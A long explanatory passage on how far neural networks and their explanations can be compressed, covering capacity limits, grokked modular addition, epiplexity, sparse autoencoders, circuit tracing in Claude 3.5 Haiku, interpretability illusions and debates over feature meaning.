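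Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out what a small network leaves off such a list. In their simplest setting, a network has room for $N$ features and must share them among several tasks. The value of feature $j$ for task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature helps with it. The best network keeps the $N$ most valuable features. Say that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that in each task the $j$-th feature helps by $1/j^2$. The common task's first five features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features spends them all on the common task. Only a network with a fifth place learns anything about the rare one.

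Small networks also forget what they learn about rare tasks. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a while, then supplied a larger batch of it, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. A small network learned a little from each batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote this progress before the next batch came. A large network had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak and its progress on the rare task accumulated.

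Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in made-up tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest of these tasks well, and they could handle examples they had never seen. The researchers regard this as only part of the reason that size helps, and they didn't test the largest language models.

In the simple setting, the small networks could have represented each task on its own. This suggests that a network may need to be larger to learn from rare examples than to keep what it learned. That would help explain why pruning hurts large models less. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20% of the model lowered the average score from 72.1 to 71.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.4 to 63.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model from the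 same family.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that models still knew common facts better than rare ones after compression. But on one of the two sets of questions, they usually lost a larger share of their accuracy on common facts than on rare ones, so compression did not simply remove rare knowledge and leave common knowledge intact.

### Two ways to add

Arithmetic should be easier to compress than facts about birds, because people know short rules for it. In the clearest case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). There are 12,769 possible sums, and a table of the answers would take about 11 kilobytes. Training used fewer than a third of the sums, but the network eventually got the others right too.

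Nanda and colleagues found that it had turned the numbers into angles. For several frequencies $w$, it computes the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$ and combines them with the school identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_w \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

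A clock shows why the network needs several frequencies. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With a single wave that goes round once in twelve hours, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 scores almost as much, 0.87. Adding a second wave that goes round five times in twelve hours raises the score for 2 by 1 and lowers the score for 3 by 0.87. The correct answer then scores 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 1.

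These few lines describe nearly everything the network does. It is an example of a trained network whose many weights can be described compactly in terms a person can follow, even though nobody programmed the method into it.

Language models seemed to work very differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several of them solve short sums and found a collection of partial rules. One neuron may activate when the result is in a certain range, and another when an operand fits a certain pattern. Each makes the matching answers a little more likely. For 47 + 38, a neuron for results between 80 and 90 and another for results ending in 5 would together favour 85. No single neuron does the sum, and the rules don't amount to the method taught in schools, so a full description would have to list them all.

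Later work has found more order than this suggests. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three language models arrange numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it advances. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) names the models as GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotating along the helix, much as the small network does. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines a 4-billion-parameter model that adds three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model's activations are arranged in an orderly way by digit and carry, and its errors cluster at the boundaries, where it gets the carry wrong by one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reuses ordinary base-10 addition for sums about months and weekdays, rather than treating them as clock arithmetic, so one procedure covers several kinds of question.

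Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests why the small network and the language models looked so different. They mixed several tasks, including clock arithmetic, into ordinary text, and the language models that learned clock arithmetic developed the same sort of waves. The waves appeared more fully in larger models and in those trained on the task more often. Training a network on nothing but clock arithmetic strongly favors the compact method. A language model also has to learn everything else in the text, so its training may produce only a rough collection of partial rules for sums.

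### Structure for a learner in a hurry

Partial rules can also be useful when a short rule exists but takes too long to carry out, as with the formula for perfect chess. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapted the two-part code to this situation by allowing only programs that finish within a time limit $T$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

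$\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that run fast enough, and $|P|$ is the length of a program in bits. The length of the selected program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data $X$, the amount of structure that a learner with limited time can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify any such rule. They trained networks to predict a row after 48 steps, and found that how much the networks learned varied greatly between rules, even though the rules were the same length. Under rule 15 the networks quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the result from randomness. Under rule 54 they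 improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure.

With rule 54, Finzi and colleagues also compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could work through the steps in between. When computing power was limited, the direct networks did better, and their description grew as the power increased. The researchers think these networks were learning a catalogue of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, probably by applying the eight-bit rule repeatedly, and the best description became much shorter. A large network may therefore contain a long list of shortcuts when a short rule would work but is too slow. The researchers don't expect the description to shrink like this often with natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

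Epiplexity can be estimated by adding up how far a network's loss lies above its final value over the course of training. A network that averages one bit per token above its final loss for a billion tokens has absorbed about a billion bits. This crude estimate is typically several times larger than the one from a more rigorous method, in which a student network learns from text generated by a teacher. That method describes the student using only the information by which the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, so the description can be far smaller than the file of weights. However, the description is unusable as a file. *Requential Coding* (2026) notes that the time needed to produce it grows exponentially with the difference between teacher and student. A recipient would also have to repeat the student's training to get the network back, and would then have the same unreadable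 weights.

By this measure, web text contained more structure than the same number of tokens of chess games or small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact value of a pixel. Structure was also only a tiny fraction of the information in text. But Finzi and colleagues derive a formula in which, with ample computing power, the amount of structure grows as the amount of data to the power $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ describes how fast the loss falls with more data. Huang and colleagues quote a $\beta$ of about 0.51 for language models. At that rate, a hundred times more text would contain about ten times more structure. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the compressible part of what a network learns has no fixed size either.

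### Facts, rules and the skills between them

How far a network can be compressed depends on what kind of knowledge it holds. Isolated facts, such as birth dates, hardly compress. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested language models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters, and newer models did not answer measurably more questions correctly than older models of the same size. The study needs to be replicated because its only author works for an AI company, but the finding is consistent with the capacity measurements.

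Rules, at the other extreme, can be compressed a great deal. An 11-kilobyte table of clock arithmetic can be reduced to a few lines, and a network can find the rule by itself with enough training on the task.

Most of what makes language models useful probably lies somewhere in between. Skills such as reasoning and following instructions compress to some extent. Li cites an estimate that models with 7 billion parameters in 2026 match models with 70 billion from 2023 on reasoning tests, but 7 billion is still far too many for a person to read. The studies of addition and of rule 54 suggest that such skills may consist of a great many partial rules and shortcuts, each fairly simple and useful in some situations. Writing them all out could fill a library, even if any one answer draws on only a few of them.

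## Can a single answer be explained by a few active features?

A network has per-input sparsity if a single answer draws on only a few of its many partial rules, so that those few are enough to explain the answer. Researchers have explained some answers from commercial models this way. Their explanations cover the main steps but omit a great deal, and the Anthropic team that produced the most detailed ones reports satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

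### Rewriting activations as a short list

A layer's activations for one token are hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each number mixes many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It learns the list from recorded activations alone, so researchers don't have to specify the features in advance.

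The version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, works as follows:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activations $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives every feature in the list a score.
2. A rule called TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results.

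In symbols,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $z$ holds the scores and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant to minimise the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The researchers choose $k$ in advance, which sets how short the list for each token will be. Older versions kept every positive score and added a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the scores. The penalty pushes most scores to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should stay large.

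Suppose that the autoencoder has learned exactly the five directions spaced evenly around a circle in the earlier example of superposition. It scores each direction by how far the activations point along it, and keeps only the top score. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, it gets the top score, so the autoencoder keeps it and restores the activations exactly. But if two features that are not neighbours are each active at strength 1, their directions add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points straight at the feature between them. The autoencoder then picks that feature, which is absent from the input, and still restores the activations exactly, so the explanation is wrong even though the loss is zero.

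Such coincidences should be rarer in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a low loss doesn't rule them out. In an extreme case that Gao and colleagues mention, an autoencoder with an unlimited list and $k = 1$ could reconstruct anything perfectly by keeping a separate entry for every possible set of activations. Its explanations would each have a single term, but they wouldn't explain anything.

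### Millions of features, few of them active

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the method could run on the commercial models of the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of its lists had 34 million features, though Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that only 12 million of these were alive. (A feature counts as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens.) Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. When they compared designs, they typically allowed 32 or 128 active features per token.

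To test how much the GPT-4 autoencoder missed, Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations at one layer with its reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-4 as usual. The predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting all the layer's activations to zero. Gao and colleagues preferred the first figure because zeroing the activations harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good.

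A longer list of features reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. The researchers' curves fitted the data much better with a term for error that no number of features would remove. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. They also found that features often activated on text with little connection to their apparent meaning, especially in GPT-4.

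In GPT-2 small, features were better terms for an explanation than the layer's raw activations because each had a narrower effect on the output. Removing one feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens, while removing one number from the activations affected about 60%.

### From a list to a mechanism

An autoencoder lists the features present at one layer but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces those steps using a related network called a transcoder. A transcoder receives the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output, so it can stand in for the neurons, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives.

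Their version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets each feature read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for the neurons' output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The cross-layer design shortens explanations because one feature can replace a whole chain of features when the original network passes the same information through many layers.

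The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, or about one in 128,000. That is very sparse, but a ten-token prompt would still have over 2,000 active features, counting a feature once for each token where it is active. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

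Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for the 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text may well be higher. Still, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts is a poor guide to how the original produced any particular answer.

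They therefore built a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It copies the original model's attention pattern, holds it fixed, and adds back the transcoder's error at each point. Its output then matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right, because adding back the errors guarantees the match. The local model might still compute the answer differently from the original.

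An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the added errors and the possible outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of the edges leading into it, and the feature activates if this sum exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might contribute 0.6 and a "say a capital" feature 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature with a threshold of 1. Neither would be enough alone, but together they would activate it.

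### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

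The researchers labeled each important feature after looking at the texts that activate it, then grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group. The word "capital" activates the "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed into "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

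The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while "say a capital" hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The swap should not have had this effect if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

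These tests have weaknesses. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to negative values that they would not normally take. Some effects on later features also follow automatically from how the intervention works. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

The result for addition was more mixed, because the diagram correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but not always what it would change to. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that handled the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum, consistent with the partial rules found in earlier studies. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the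 features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### How short is the explanation?

The Dallas diagram can be read in a minute, but the full graph behind such a diagram can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by calculating how much each node influences the output along all possible paths, then keeping the most influential nodes and edges. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

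They also pruned one graph to several sizes. Its prompt introduces an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, and the model has to complete the acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph explains. Errors and pruned nodes both count as unexplained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
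| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram with 27 nodes, about as many as a patient reader could study, accounts for a little over half of what is measured. This is an easy case, since pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The published diagrams are even shorter, because researchers merge features into groups by hand and omit parts that seem obvious, such as features that indicate a sum is about numbers. The model needs those parts, but they don't help a reader see how it got this particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain, so nobody has said how much the short Dallas diagram leaves out.

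Merging features also hides differences between them. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A single box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore stand for different features on different prompts. This matters less when explaining one answer than when explaining the whole network.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement of their own method, and they stress that the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They conclude that a faithful description would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

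### What the graphs leave out

The most obvious gap is the transcoder's error. An error node feeds into other nodes, but nothing feeds into it, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals, which Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Text this odd is hard for a transcoder trained on more ordinary text, yet someone might particularly want an explanation of how the model responds to it.

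Another gap is that the graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved, because the local model copies the attention pattern. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show how the model found that word, which is the interesting step. Researchers already know how this works in much simpler models, where attention picks out the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

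The third gap is a problem for per-input sparsity itself, because the *absence* of a feature can explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which promote declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks it a question. When the question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. A graph of only active features leaves out the suppressed features, which are needed to explain why the model answered. Including every inactive feature would add tens of millions that are mostly irrelevant to the prompt.

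Ameisen and colleagues get around this by comparing prompts. When they replace Michael Jordan with the invented Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active, and comparing the two graphs shows what those features do. The explanation may still be short, but it now also depends on someone choosing a good second prompt.

The researchers also measured how faithful the graphs are in general. Over 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the original model and compared the effects on other features with those expected from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement in the same way, the changes were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains, and researchers have to test each chain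 that matters, as they did with Texas.

### Readable features in a random network

Labels can also mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. If a method finds meaningful features only because training put them there, it should do much worse on the random versions.

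For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had another language model describe them. They checked how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which each feature activated. In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where the network received fresh random noise in place of each occurrence of a word.

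A random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "serendipitous" and the label will be accurate. But the feature reflects the input text and is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few words at every layer, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

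This result shows that readable features are not enough, but it doesn't undermine the Dallas example. A random network gives useless predictions, so it has no correct answer to trace or change. The evidence that the Texas features matter is that intervening on them changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", whereas their labels could have looked just as good without that effect.

### Losing to a simpler tool

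In March 2025, the month in which Anthropic published circuit tracing, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In its tests, they had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is about the simplest tool available. It takes the activations $x$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w^{T}x + b)$$

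where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

The result was awkward because autoencoders were supposed to find the properties that a network represents. If harmful intent were one of these properties, or a combination of a few, the features should have made it easy to detect. Gao and colleagues had reported that single features did better than single activations on 61 yes-or-no tasks. But a single activation is a weak baseline, because a probe can use all the activations at once. Ameisen and colleagues themselves list it as a known shortcoming of autoencoders that they perform poorly at classification.

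Lindsey and colleagues reply that a probe can only test an idea someone already has. They expect that finding the right idea will often be the hardest step, and they give an example in which their own first guess was wrong. Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

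Once someone suspects that the model chooses rhymes in advance, a probe may be the easier way to check. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and regard probes and graphs as complementary. They say that when a graph works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, though tests take longer. They describe their method as a "stepping stone" and expect something better to replace the cross-layer transcoder.

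The defence is reasonable for explanations, because a probe for harmful intent would show that the model had detected the intent, but not how this led to a refusal. It doesn't support the stronger claim that autoencoders recover the network's own basic parts, because a feature list can suggest useful hypotheses even if it divides up the network in the wrong way.

### A short list of unspoken words

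More recent work at Anthropic uses terms that don't need labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one. It then averages over positions and a thousand prompts:

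$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the list reflects the words those activations tend to make the model produce in general, rather than their effect in one particular sentence.

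For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but in the middle layers the lens ranked words such as "halfway" and "done" highly. These words appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model's activations apparently represented how far the count had got.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and only a fairly small number of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and process its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This supports a limited kind of sparsity, in which a short list of words describes much of what the model is using to reason about a given input at a given moment.

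The list has its own gaps because the lens, in its basic form, covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also partly choose how many words to allow in a combination, as they do with $k$ in an autoencoder. A list that contains "halfway" doesn't explain how the model worked out that it was halfway. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, including much of what keeps its sentences grammatical, so a few words may summarise the reasoning behind an answer but leave most of the computation that produced the sentence unexplained.

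## Do explanations of single answers add up to a short account of the whole network?

A diagram like the one for Dallas and Austin explains one sentence. Researchers could in principle draw one for every sentence, and each might be short, but nobody could read them all. The explanations add up to a short account of the whole network only if they reuse the same parts and those parts mean the same thing each time.

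### Counting the parts

The autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has a list of 16 million features. Suppose that 100 of them are active on one token. Picking out those 100 takes

$$\log_2\binom{16{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx 1{,}900 \text{ bits}$$

or less than a quarter of a kilobyte. If every feature has a ten-word label, the labels of the active ones come to 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. That is a lot more than the five lines of the apnea scorecard, but a patient reader could manage it.

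However, the 1,900 bits only pick out entries from a list that the reader must already have. Labels for all 16 million features would total 160 million words, which would take more than three and a half years to read at eight hours a day. The labels also leave out how the features affect one another. The 100 active features form only 4,950 pairs, but all 16 million form about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$, which would take a person four million years to check at one pair a second.

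To make the difference exact, let $S(x)$ be the set of features needed to explain the network's answer to input $x$. Per-input sparsity means that $|S(x)|$, the number of features in this set, is small for every $x$. Global sparsity means that the sets are small even when put together:

$$\Big|\bigcup_x S(x)\Big| \text{ is small}$$

If each token's set has 100 features, the combined set could have anywhere from 100 to 16 million. If no two tokens shared a feature, the combined set would reach 16 million after 160,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Real tokens share many features, but the combined set still gets close to its maximum, since only 7% of the GPT-4 autoencoder's features stayed inactive over 10 million tokens.

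Having few features in the whole network doesn't guarantee short explanations of single answers either. If a network had 500 features and all of them were active on every input, a person could read the whole list in 20 minutes, but every answer would depend on all 500 features.

### Connections that hold on every prompt

The edges of an attribution graph depend on the prompt because they include the features' activations. But the connection strengths come largely from fixed weights, so researchers could leave out the activations and write one table of connections for all prompts.

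Superposition fills such a table with noise, because when feature directions overlap, almost every feature has some connection to almost every other. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that some of the interactions between parts of a network therefore don't matter for the output. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with their transcoders, where features that are never active together could still have strong connections.

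Looking at one prompt makes it easier to distinguish real connections from accidental ones, as a rough calculation shows. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01. Suppose a real connection has a strength of 0.03. Among 16 million features, about 43,000 would have a connection at least that strong by chance. Among the 100 features active on one token, the expected number of such chance connections is 0.27, so the real connection would usually stand out.

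Averaging the edges over many prompts removes pairs of features that are never active together, but it also hides rare connections. A connection of strength 1 that is used on one token in a million has an average of 0.000001. An accidental connection of strength 0.01 between two features that are active together on one token in a hundred has an average of 0.0001, a hundred times larger. To see the rare connection, a researcher must already have a prompt that uses it and draw the graph for that prompt.

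### Lists that grow with the space available

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with room for about 4,000 and 32,000 features on a small language model, and both sizes used nearly all of their room. If the network had a definite set of features, a large enough transcoder would have room left over. When they compared the feature directions, they found that the larger transcoders had mostly split features from the smaller ones into narrower features.

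*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives a simple example of why this happens. A short list might have features for circle, square, red, blue and green, so that a blue square activates two of them. A longer list can have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", which takes six features instead of five but activates only one at a time. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, the first kind of list needs 200 features and the second needs 10,000. Training that rewards having few active features per token can therefore make the overall list much longer.

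The same pressure can leave unexpected gaps in what a feature covers. If a list contains both "women's names" and "the name Lily", Lily activates two features. The autoencoder can reduce this to one by learning "women's names other than Lily" instead of "women's names". Someone who looks at a few examples will probably label this feature "women's names", and will then be puzzled when it doesn't activate in a sentence about Lily.

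Researchers have tried to find out whether one list of features is the right one. Grindrod reports that in 2025 Leask and colleagues compared a smaller autoencoder with a larger one. The larger one had useful features that the smaller one lacked, but some of its other features could be broken down into features from the smaller list. So neither list was both complete and basic. Grindrod considers this result preliminary because it involved only two autoencoders. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, pushes some groups of features harder than others to be general, which reduces both the splitting and the holes. This is an improvement, but researchers still choose the number of features.

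### Meanings that change with the text

Even a very long list would be useful if its labels were reliable. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how a label can fail. BERT is an early Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. The researchers read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer.

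The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed from one dataset to another. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have called it a song neuron.

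This was typical. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Annotators found a common pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, against 14% of sets drawn at random, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences from one dataset that lie furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not that direction represents anything in the network. The researchers also found some directions along which particular words became steadily more common in more than one dataset, so some of the meanings were probably real.

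*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial defence. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that they are more likely to do the same thing everywhere. Its examples for each neuron also come from at least two kinds of text. But it concedes that the illusion could still occur, and it doesn't examine what the neurons do when weakly active.

A change of format can be enough to make an explanation fail. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, matches the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with its letter, A, B, C or D. The model's attention is divided into heads, separate units that each select which parts of the text to draw information from. Out of 5,120 heads and 80 blocks of neurons, 32 heads and 13 blocks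 accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 parts from the model's run on one question into its run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

Some of the heads attended directly to the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the information these heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without making the heads worse at the task. They guessed that this information encodes an item's position in a list, such as "third". They also described the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, which is about as close to an explanation in a few terms as one could hope for in a model of this size.

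The explanation still held when they removed the introduction to the question or changed the punctuation between the answers. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the shrunken heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So "third item" was only partly right, and the heads must also use something specific to the usual letters. The explanation was better than one for a single answer because it covered many questions, but it did not cover all multiple-choice questions.

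### Can a feature mean something by itself?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Holists hold that it does, while atomists such as Jerry Fodor hold that a word can have its meaning whatever other words mean. If atomism is right about a network's features, a reader can go through the list of features one label at a time, but if holism is right, the reader also needs to know how the features relate to each other.

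Grindrod defends holism about language models. These models represent words as points, with similar words close together. Two models can use quite different spaces and still give a word the same neighbours, so Grindrod argues that a word's neighbours matter rather than its position. Features threaten this view because they suggest that a model might build the meaning of "king" out of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", without needing "queen" or "prince".

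One argument for this alternative is that an autoencoder can rebuild a word's activations by adding features together, so the features must be parts of the word's meaning. Grindrod replies with an analogy in which someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be identical and can be reused to form different words, but a strip of paper isn't part of a word's meaning.

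Features look more meaningful than strips of paper, as Grindrod admits, but they don't look like basic ingredients. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the word "growing" noticeably activates four features of a small model, and the one for "grow" accounts for most of the activation. Other lists of features include ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and pilots' licences. Grindrod would treat features as something like extra words, with their own neighbours. That only works if features can be counted, which is awkward because features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that there is probably nothing meaningful halfway between a feature for Helen Keller and one for Jane Goodall.

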